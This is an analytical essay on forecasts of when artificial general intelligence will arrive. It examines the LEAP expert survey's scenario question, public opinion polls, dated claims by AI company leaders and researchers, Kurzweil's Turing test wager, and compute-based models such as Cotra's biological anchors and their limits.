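Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the mismatch. A pseudonymous writer on the same forum, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then worked out how far the answers could diverge. Take an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23 percent likely. She also thinks that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice with 90 percent probability if progress really is rapid, and with 20 percent probability if it isn't. Finally, she expects about 85 percent of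 panellists to choose "rapid" in the first case and 20 percent in the second. (The last two figures are rounded versions of titotal's.)

| What she is asked | Her best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid", if the institute scores squared errors? | 35% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid", if the institute scores absolute errors? | 20% |

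The 36 percent is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20. Under squared-error scoring, which LEAP uses, her best answer is the average of the two shares weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20. Under absolute-error scoring, her best answer is the share she expects in the more likely case. An expert who had the same view of the panel, understood all this and still answered 23 percent would think rapid progress only about 5 percent likely, because 0.05 × 85 + 0.95 × 20 is about 23.

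Few panellists probably did such a calculation in the middle of a long survey. The scenarios filled three and a half pages, and the survey did not repeat the question at the end. One superforecaster, David Mathers, later said he had given his own probability of rapid progress by mistake. The 23 percent is probably an average of answers to two or three different questions, in unknown proportions.

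The institute accepted that it had described the result wrongly. The corrected paper says that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" the world is closest to the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, and his colleagues still defended asking experts to predict the panel's answers. They argued that people may disagree even in 2030 about which scenario came true, so the institute needs a fixed way to settle the question in order to score and reward forecasts. Karger added that a panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give useful information about what his peers will say. He also pointed out that the paper's main findings rest on many other questions.

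That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know what experts believe about 2030. A panellist who gives rapid progress a 50% chance and trusts the panel may give the same answer as one who thinks the panel will choose at random. titotal suggests asking for the probability of each scenario directly and adding a question about the panel that the institute can score. The same two questions would improve LEAP's AGI forecast by separating the date of AGI from the time needed to convince people.

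Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious. It includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and no scenario described less progress. Panellists who expected less could still choose "slow" as the nearest match, but the label may have encouraged them to treat a lot of progress as the minimum. The objection is stronger for robots than for software. By wave 8, the median expert expected AI to succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2030, compared with half of such jobs in the slow scenario.

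*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a later Forecasting Research Institute study of economists, again reports probabilities of what will happen, giving 47 percent for moderate progress by 2030 and 14 percent for rapid progress. The rapid figure is well below LEAP's 23 percent, but the two samples differ, and the institute reported their results differently.

The scenario result also seems inconsistent with the AGI dates, because it implies a 23 percent chance of something like AGI by 2030, while the dates imply only a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, since the first is an average and the second is a product of medians, and "closest to rapid" is easier to satisfy than the full AGI definition. But quoting only one of them would give an incomplete picture of the panel's view of AGI in the 2030s.

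### What ordinary people expect

LEAP's public sample consists largely of people who worked hard on the institute's earlier projects. The institute invited about 2,600 of them through an online research platform, then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended at high school. It weighted the answers to match the US population by age, gender, race, income, education and party. This weighting can't correct for unusual patience or interest, and the median member spent 29 minutes on each of the first three waves.

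The general public usually expects less from AI than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute published no AGI year for the public from wave 8, but it did publish a date for a much narrower ability. The public expected AI to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80 percent success rate, in 2037. The median expert expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028.

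The public's long-run date is hard to reconcile with its own short-run forecast. When the survey opened, the best AI could manage tasks of about 1.5 hours at that success rate, and the median member of the public expected 3 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling in about eight months. At the same pace, AI would reach eight hours around the end of 2027, a decade before the date they gave. They may have expected progress to slow sharply, but it seems more likely that they based their 2026 answer on the baseline and their later date on a general sense that such things take a long time.

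Judging by another survey, the public seems to expect human-level AI much sooner than experts do. The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes its first rounds, one in 2021 and two in 2023, with 3,500 responses in total. According to *Public opinion on AI safety* (2023), a summary of the results from nationally representative samples, the median respondent in 2023 thought AI would have "general intelligence" in two years. The medians for human-level AI, superintelligence and sentient AI were all five years.

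Taken literally, survey answers from 2023 imply that the typical American expected AGI in 2025 and both human-level AI and superintelligence in 2028. The median LEAP expert, answering in 2026, said 2050, even assuming that AGI arrives this century. So the public expects slower progress than the experts in one survey and expects AGI decades sooner in the other.

The most likely explanation is that the two groups had very different things in mind. LEAP's panellists read detailed criteria for how each question would be resolved. The AIMS respondents received no definitions of AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence, according to the Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*.

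Their answers suggest that many didn't use the terms as specialists do. Most specialists' definitions require an AGI to be at least as good as people at a wide range of work, so it could hardly arrive three years before human-level AI. The Sentience Institute takes the answers to mean that people expect AI to become general in its abilities first and to match humans shortly afterwards. That view is coherent, because a chatbot that can discuss any subject, though often badly, is general in an everyday sense. By that standard, an estimate of two years was plausible in 2023.

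The identical medians for human-level AI and superintelligence are harder to explain. Respondents may have believed that AI would surpass people almost as soon as it matched them. Or they may not have distinguished between the two, and answered "five years" for anything that sounded advanced and fairly close. A pollster could find out by asking a random half of the sample when to expect a concrete achievement, such as an AI that can do any office job, and asking the other half when to expect "AGI".

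Other well-known polls about the future of AI don't produce a date. Murphy and colleagues note that the Pew Research Center asks Americans what impact AI will have over the next 20 years, but in a form that no one could later mark right or wrong. The answers reflect hopes and fears about AI. Dates given for AGI may reflect much the same thing when AGI is left undefined, since a worried person can express alarm by naming a very near year.

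The AIMS dates are therefore weak evidence about when a working system will exist, but they matter for politics. In the same 2023 survey, 63 percent of respondents supported a ban on AGI that is smarter than humans, and only 23 percent trusted AI companies to put safety before profits. The dates also suggest that different audiences could interpret a public demonstration quite differently. If a company demonstrated a qualifying system in 2032, many ordinary people might think that AGI had arrived years before, while most of the LEAP panel might still be waiting for evidence about the remaining occupations.

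## Dates set by the people building AGI

People who run AI companies mostly give much earlier dates than the expert panels do. The median LEAP expert said 2050, while Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away.

A developer's date for AGI may be a target rather than a prediction. A prediction is what the speaker thinks will happen, while a target is what a team is trying to achieve, and a team can sensibly aim for something it will probably miss. Developers also make sales claims, which promote a product or company without committing anyone to a statement that could turn out false. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* reports an example, Google's description of its Genie 4 model as a "key stepping stone" to AGI. The phrase contains no date, and a company could say the same of almost any useful model.

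### Carmack and Sutton's prototype by 2030

John Carmack, who programmed the video games Doom and Quake, founded Keen Technologies in 2022 to work on AGI and raised $20 million. In September 2023 he partnered with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. According to Amii's announcement, *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), they aim to build "a genuine AI prototype by 2030" and, as part of that work, to produce and record "signs of life" from an AGI.

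The 2030 date was a target for a prototype. Taproot Edmonton's *Tech pioneers partner to create artificial general intelligence by 2030* reports that Sutton called it "truly audacious" for such a small team to think it could even contribute. The article's headline mentions neither the prototype nor Sutton's doubt.

Carmack had made a separate prediction in an interview earlier that year, Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*. He gave a 60 percent chance of clear signs of life by 2030, up from 50 percent three or four years before, and a 95 percent chance by 2050. By "signs of life" he meant a being, running on computers, that most people recognise as intelligent, conscious and roughly on a human level, even if it has little economic effect. Most people would have to see such a system to recognise it, so his prediction includes something close to a public demonstration.

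Later in the interview he described a lower standard, a creature like a toddler that can't multiply but can learn from a teacher. A system could meet that standard without most people thinking it was on their level, which would make his 60 percent forecast hard to score.

The 60 percent is also for the whole field, not Keen alone. Carmack told his investors that he probably wouldn't make the breakthrough himself, and he put his own chance at "a couple percent". That chance justifies the attempt if AGI is worth as much as he thinks. A 2 percent chance of $1 trillion is worth $20 billion on average, a thousand times what Keen had raised.

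He based his forecast on the components, expecting sufficient hardware to be commonly available within a decade, or by about 2033, and the software to need only a few tens of thousands of lines of code. He expected the software to be this short because human DNA contains less than a gigabyte of information, with perhaps 40 megabytes for the brain. This comparison supports the view that a short program exists, but it is little guide to how long people will take to find one, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years.

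Carmack thought the field still needed about half a dozen insights. If there are six and they are independent, a 60 percent chance of having them all by 2030 requires a 92 percent chance of each (0.92⁶ is about 0.6). That is a lot of confidence in discoveries nobody can yet describe. The required chance of each is lower if one discovery makes the others easier.

Keen has stayed small. Notes by Lex's *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots* describes a team of six. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) covers a robot Carmack presented that year, which plays a real Atari console with a camera and a mechanical joystick. He wanted to test learning in a world that doesn't pause while the program computes. The robot is far from a system most people would call their equal, but he had always planned several years of small experiments before a large one.

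Sutton left in July 2026 to start Oak Lab with his collaborator Khurram Javed (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). They want to build an agent that keeps learning as it runs and uses about 20 watts, roughly as much power as a human brain. Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need "fundamentally new ideas". The partnership that set the 2030 target has ended, but Carmack's 60 percent estimate did not depend on it.

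### Kurzweil's 2029 and the $20,000 wager

Ray Kurzweil predicted much earlier that the hardware and software for human-level AI would exist by 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) summarises his argument that machines will match the brain's raw capacity because computing is getting exponentially cheaper, and that accelerating brain research will let scientists reverse-engineer the brain and write programs that think like a person.

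The second step has held up less well than the first. Developers built today's models by training them on enormous amounts of text, with little help from reverse-engineering the brain. Kurzweil may still be right about the date, but if AGI arrives by a different route than he predicted, his success would be weak evidence for his method. He kept the 2029 date in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

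Kurzweil's date, unusually, has written resolution criteria. In *Bet 1* (Kapor, 2002), the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. The $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor is right and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he is wrong. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the wager.

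Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the procedure. Three judges each hold two-hour text conversations with one computer and three people, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. All four candidates may invent a life history. The computer has to pass two tests:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the people.

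A computer would pass the first test and fail the second if all three judges thought it was human but ranked it below the same two people. Its median rank would be 2, and it would beat only one person.

Luck would also affect the result. If the computer imitated humans perfectly and each judge accused one of the four candidates at random, each judge would have a 75 percent chance of missing the computer, and at least two would miss it 84 percent of the time. The rules call for at least three such trials in a session but don't say how many the computer must pass. A perfect imitator would pass the first test in at least one of three trials more than 99 percent of the time, but in all three only 60 percent of the time. A committee with one member from each side and a third chosen by those two would have to decide how many passes are required.

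Forecasters have mostly favoured Kurzweil to win his bet. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave him an 85 percent chance on Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Their median date for a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test was then May 2029, which implies a chance only somewhat above 50 percent by the end of that year, so they apparently considered the wager's test easier. Neither test checks whether a machine can learn a job or remember last month's work, so Kurzweil could win before anyone builds an AGI.

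### What the laboratory heads say now

Hassabis has repeatedly brought forward his date for AGI. He long said that it was at least five to ten years away, according to 程 (2026) in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, and early in 2026 he shortened this to three to five. That May he told an audience at Stanford that he expected AGI in about 2030, "plus or minus a year" (McDowell, 2026). Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'* that in October he told the *Wall Street Journal* that AGI was two to three years away and that he was "updating nearer and nearer".

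Part of this shift is just time passing. The midpoint of three to five years from January 2026 is January 2030, and the midpoint of two to three years from October 2026 is April 2029, only nine months earlier. The far end of the range moved more, from early 2031 to late 2029. Kanchwala also notes that news outlets disagree about what Hassabis said earlier in the year. In May 2023, Hassabis already thought AGI could be "just a few years" away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*), but "could be" means only that an early date is possible.

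Hassabis counts a system as AGI only if it has the full range of human cognitive abilities, including original thought, and he has proposed an "Einstein test" for it. Kanchwala describes the test as training an AI only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity. 程 gives the cut-off as 1901 and says the AI would have to reproduce Einstein's papers of 1905. Both versions are closer to the "full AGI" of Shane Legg, Hassabis's co-founder, than to Legg's "minimal AGI", so Hassabis now expects the harder milestone slightly before Legg's published range for it, about 2031 to 2034.

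Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, or by January 2028. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that "powerful AI", his preferred term for AGI, could be one to two years away but might take considerably longer. The one-to-two-year range also ends in January 2028, so his early scenario had not changed in a year.

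Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Bloomberg in January 2025 that somebody would probably develop AGI during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029. That October he announced internal goals of having an AI able to work as a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might completely fail to meet these goals. An automated researcher could speed up work on AGI, but it wouldn't itself have to be good at law or architecture.

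Other people in the industry say that AGI already exists. The investor Marc Andreessen said in June 2026 that "we crossed that about 3 months ago" (Hale, 2026). In September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or a test. The *State of AI Report 2026* likewise gives a date, "AGI 2027", without defining the term.

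In March 2024, Yann LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 to found his own company, doubts large language models, the method that most of the other dates rely on. Hassabis told CMSWire that LeCun thinks they are "some kind of dead end". Hassabis himself is confident that they are at least a key component of AGI, but unsure whether they are the whole of it.

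| Who, and when | Date | Kind | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2002 | By the end of 2029 | Prediction | No computer passes the wager's test |
| Carmack, 2023 | 60% by 2030 | Prediction | Nothing on its own, as he allowed a 40% chance of failure |
| Carmack and Sutton, 2023 | 2030 | Target | Doesn't apply, but they miss it if there is no prototype |
| Amodei, January 2025 | By January 2028 | Prediction | People still do many mental tasks better |
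| Altman, October 2025 | March 2028 | Target | Doesn't apply, but OpenAI misses it if its AI can't do research alone |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Prediction | AI still lacks some human cognitive ability |
| Andreessen, Brockman and Huang, 2026 | Already here | Closest to a sales claim | Nothing, without a threshold |

The last label describes the statements and not the speakers' motives. Brockman may sincerely believe that AGI is here.

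### Interested parties with inside knowledge

An early date can help a company attract investors, staff and customers. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, and Andreessen's firm invests in those companies. Carmack said at the 2023 launch that AGI could make him a trillionaire. Hassabis complained at Stanford that some of his peers were "way too certain" and suggested that ulterior motives, such as raising money, might be behind some of the messaging. He also has commercial interests, as Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

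All this makes the dates less informative, though it doesn't show that they are wrong. Suppose you think there is a 30 percent chance that a certain chief executive privately expects AGI within three years, and a 90 percent chance that she will say so in public if she does. Suppose also that if she had no reason to exaggerate, there would be only a 10 percent chance of her saying it if she didn't believe it. Hearing her say it should then raise your estimate to 79 percent (0.27 ÷ 0.34). If her need for investors raises that 10 percent to 60, your estimate should rise to only 39 percent (0.27 ÷ 0.69). Both estimates are the chance that she believes the forecast, not the chance that it is right.

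Sceptics can have financial interests too. Sutton and LeCun both founded companies on the premise that the leading approach is inadequate, and they would find it harder to raise money if investors thought OpenAI was about to build AGI.

The usual reply to the charge of bias is that company leaders have seen models that outsiders haven't, which is true and can matter. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 came from an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the best model it had released. Its staff had evidence of what AI could do in mathematics before outsiders could have known.

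This advantage is short-lived, however. Hassabis said at Stanford that the public can use roughly what the leading laboratories have after "just a few months". An insider's forecast should therefore resemble the one a well-informed outsider will make a few months later. Those months can make a big difference. In the second half of 2026, the Metaculus median moved from February 2033 to November 2030, so someone who saw early what changed the forecasters' minds could reasonably have predicted a date two years before theirs. But a few months' lead can't easily explain the two-decade gap between Hassabis and the median LEAP expert. Different thresholds and different views about the remaining obstacles must account for most of it.

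A change in one person's forecast is more useful than the forecast itself, because a constant tendency to exaggerate would affect the old and new dates equally. Hassabis's shift from 5–10 years to 2–3 years is therefore evidence that insiders' views have changed, but it is weaker evidence because his circumstances changed too. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, its parent company. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that Google's next flagship model was months late at the time and that senior researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. A company in that position has more reason than before to tell its staff that AGI is close, as Hassabis did in his note announcing the change.

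## How much computing and robot hardware is needed

Kurzweil and Carmack both based their dates partly on when computers would be powerful enough for AGI. Such a forecast requires an estimate of how much computing power AGI needs. Most people who have made one started from the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence.

### How fast the brain computes

Forecasters usually measure the size of a computing job in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one addition or multiplication. They measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second.

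In 1998, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He compared the retina with computer vision programs that did a similar job, then scaled the result up to the size of the brain. Kurzweil settled on about 10¹⁶ in 2005.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods for estimating this. He most trusted the method based on counting the brain's signals. Neurons send each other electrical spikes across junctions called synapses, and roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes cross the brain's synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each one, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

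Carlsmith gave less weight to Moravec's method of scaling up from one part of the brain, because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does and the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain. A third method uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and at body temperature the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't do the equivalent of more than that many FLOP per second. Carlsmith only briefly discussed the fourth method, which uses the brain's communication bandwidth.

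He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. The second number is a million times the first, and he warned that the science is far from settled. For example, biologists have had a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. The worm has only 302 neurons, so a lack of computing power is unlikely to be the reason.

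Carlsmith's best guess implies that the processors needed to run a human-level mind were already cheap in 2020. Ten V100 chips would have been enough, each performing about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and costing around $10,000. They would also have needed enough memory and fast enough connections to it, which his estimate leaves out.

### A childhood's worth of computing

Training a model also takes computing power, far more than running it once. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture but took a billion times as much to train.

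People also need years of training, so the computing a brain does by adulthood gives a rough target for training a machine to an adult's level. A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does 10¹⁵ × 10⁹, or 10²⁴, FLOP in its first billion seconds, which is about 32 years. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's main range, the target is 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

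| Model | Release | Training FLOP | Human lifetimes at 10¹⁵ per second | Human lifetimes at 10¹⁷ per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | About 10²³ | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 | 0.21 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 460 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 | 5 |

Companies rarely publish these numbers. When Epoch AI infers one from benchmark scores, its estimate is typically off by a factor of about two, which hardly matters here.

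By this measure, developers had enough hardware before GPT-4 came out, and by 2025 they had enough even at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If the chips did useful work 40 percent of the time, the site could do a human lifetime of computing in 28 minutes. But GPT-4 plainly wasn't an AGI, and neither was Grok 4 by any of the stricter definitions.

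Carlsmith's figures don't contradict this, since he asked only how much computing would be enough with the right software. A child learns with a brain that evolution has shaped for hundreds of millions of years, and no one knows how to write a learning program that gets as much out of 10²⁴ FLOP. Present methods also vary widely in how much ability they get from a given amount of computing. Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final training run than for the weaker GPT-4.5, although it probably used more in total, including experiments.

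The amount of hardware needed for AGI falls as researchers find better software methods. A forecast of when there will be enough hardware has to include progress in both hardware and software.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. She estimated when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her date is for a component of AGI, because a developer who can afford a training run still has to carry it out successfully.

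She began with how much computing the training would take using the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she took several quantities from biology as reference points, or anchors:

- The lifetime anchor is the 10²⁴ FLOP or so that a brain performs between birth and adulthood.
- The evolution anchor is all the computing done by the nervous systems of every animal in evolutionary history. Her median for this was about 10⁴¹ FLOP, though a later review gives 10⁴⁵. Nematode worms are so numerous that she could ignore all other animals.
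- Three neural network anchors assume a model that does about as much computing per second as a brain and learns the way current models do. They differ in how long the model must work before its trainers can tell whether it did well, from seconds to years. Longer tasks make training more expensive, because every practice attempt takes longer.
- The genome anchor uses the amount of information in human DNA to set the size of the model.

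Cotra gave each anchor a weight according to how plausible she found it and combined them into one spread of probabilities. She then projected how much computing a developer could buy. This depends on how much the developer will spend and how many FLOP a dollar buys. Better algorithms stretch the total further, and the result is known as effective compute:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain in efficiency since 2020

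Training becomes affordable in the year when effective compute reaches the requirement. Cotra's median was around 2050.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, finds that most of it held up well. Companies did improve AI mainly by using more computing, and Cotra predicted their spending and the price of chips fairly accurately. Her serious mistake was to underestimate progress in algorithms. She expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch AI's figure for the following years is 3 times. She had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She chose a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on something as broad as transformative AI. Later research found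 that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like the one in that study. Cotra had said that she spent less time on her estimate of algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

The error compounds every year. The review puts the forecast growth in effective compute at 3.6-fold a year and the actual growth at 10.7-fold. Suppose AGI needed 10¹² times as much effective compute as developers had in 2020, which is roughly the distance involved. At 3.6-fold a year they would get there in about 22 years, or 2042. At 10.7-fold they would need less than 12 years and would arrive in 2032. (Cotra's own date was later than 2042 partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly once training runs became very expensive.)

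In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She gave it a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. She changed her forecast partly because AI had progressed surprisingly fast and training on short tasks looked more promising. She had also lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, so part of the shift comes from a change of definition.

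In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI helping with AI research, which brought the model's median forward from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put newer figures into Davidson's model and got about 2030. With the measured growth rates alone, his result was late 2034. The further shift to 2030 came from a rough guess that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate around 2.5 percent of AI research tasks.

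### What the critics got right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the approach. He thought that biology was a poor guide to what a machine needs, and that researchers would probably find a new method that made the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such method had appeared by early 2026 and that progress had stayed fairly smooth. Yudkowsky's argument that 2050 was too late a forecast has held up better than Cotra's median. He reasoned that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would look for better ones and probably find them sooner.

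The strangeness of the anchors has little effect on the estimates, because the very high and very low ones roughly cancel out. Using only the anchor based on a brain-sized network trained on tasks that take hours to days gives nearly the same estimates.

A blogger called nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two guesses. He was thinking mainly of Moore's law, the long-run fall in the price of computing, which has not been the problem so far. But he also pointed out that the figure for algorithms rested on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra used fixed numbers rather than ranges for some growth rates. If effective compute could grow anywhere from 3-fold to 11-fold a year, closing a 10¹²-fold gap would take between 11.5 and 25 years. Her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early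 as those now typically forecast.

Astral Codex Ten notes approvingly that the corrected model's forecast of 2030 matches current opinion. The match is weak support for the model, because the people who hold that opinion have seen the same growth figures. Events since 2020 have tested Cotra's projections of how much computing developers would have, but nobody can test her estimate of how much AGI needs until someone builds it.

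An error in that estimate matters less while effective compute grows this fast. If AGI needs a thousand times more effective compute than Cotra assumed, growth of 10.7-fold a year would make up the difference in about three years, compared with about ten years at 2-fold a year.

### Whether growth can last until 2030

The computing used to train leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*. In September 2025, Epoch AI's report *AI in 2030* argued that this growth could continue to the end of the decade. It listed a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely causes of a slowdown. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the report, but not all of the trends can continue.

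**Chips.** Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power used in training runs is growing 5-fold. If both trends held, a run that used 1 percent of the world's AI chips today would need 32 percent of them in five years.

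Developers have some room to take a larger share of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the working supply at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half, by Epoch AI's estimate. Longer training times account for about a third of the growth in the size of training runs since 2018. Training times can't keep increasing for much longer, because a company that spends years on one run will finish behind a rival that started later with better chips. Epoch AI therefore expects that growth could slow after 2027, unless developers use more chips to compensate.

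**Electricity.** AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity worldwide at the end of 2025, as much as New York State uses at its peak. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, one gigawatt at the end of 2026 would become 28 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Companies are more likely to spread a training run over many sites, and Epoch AI has outlined how a dozen sites could share a 10-gigawatt run. Its analysts think power is less of a bottleneck than most people suppose.

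Known construction plans point to slower growth. Meta's Hyperion site should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. That is about two and a half times what Colossus 2 has now, which works out to 2.2-fold growth a year. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so any bigger site that opens by then must already be under way.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The cost of a leading training run grows about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, if a leading run costs $1 billion in 2026, its 2030 equivalent would cost $150 billion. Investors have begun to show some doubt. *Nasdaq falls 2.9% as AI buildout risk shifts to suppliers* (Linford, 2026) reports that the index fell after Amazon's capital spending passed $77 billion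 in a single quarter, more than twice its cash flow.

**Data.** *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers will have used up the human-written text worth training on by the end of this decade. *Trends in AI* gives no date for this. The essay forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so progress like that of the six years after ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. Developers could partly make up for the shortage of text with model-written text and with trial-and-error training on tasks that a computer can mark.

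Politics could delay construction before any of these limits does. Nine candidates for governor wanted to pause new data centres shortly before the November 2026 US elections, according to *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races* (Linford, 2026). Thirteen states account for 70 percent of the capacity planned for 2028, and ten of them were electing governors.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, looked at Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026. Globaia reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck in computing, data or algorithms for the next 12 months, though METR had changed its mind on this several times while it worked.

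A moderate slowdown in computing growth wouldn't change forecasts for 2030 much. Suppose physical computing for training grows only as fast as chip sales, 2.5-fold a year, while algorithms keep improving 3-fold. Effective compute would then grow 7.5-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold. After four years, developers would have about a quarter of the effective compute they would have had at the faster rate, putting them eight or nine months behind. The delay would be longer if a chip shortage also limited the experiments researchers need to improve algorithms. Forecasts for the mid-2030s and later are at greater risk, which is why 80,000 Hours expects the yearly chance of AGI to drop if it hasn't arrived by about 2032.

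### Whether AGI needs a body

If AGI means mental work alone, computing is the only hardware it needs. HLMI also requires a capable robot, as does meeting the criteria in Barnett's Metaculus question, which include one physical task.

Robots are well behind software. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says robots succeed at only 12 percent of household tasks. The best system reaches 89.4 percent on RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, but simulations are much more orderly than real kitchens. Even 89.4 percent is low for a machine that works alone, because a robot with that success rate would complete ten tasks in a row only about a third of the time.

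Driverless cars are the main exception. Waymo was providing about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities in 2025, and the Chinese service Apollo Go completed 11 million driverless rides that year, 175 percent more than the year before. Both operate mostly where the weather is good, with people on call to help remotely, and their cars don't have to pick up objects.

How much a physical requirement delays AGI depends on what has to be demonstrated. One expensive prototype is enough to show that a machine can do a task, but HLMI also requires the machine to be cheaper than a worker. A robot that costs $100,000 and works 4,000 hours a year for five years costs $5 an hour before power and repairs, which would undercut most wages in rich countries. But if it succeeds at only one task in eight, a worker still has to be there to do the other seven.

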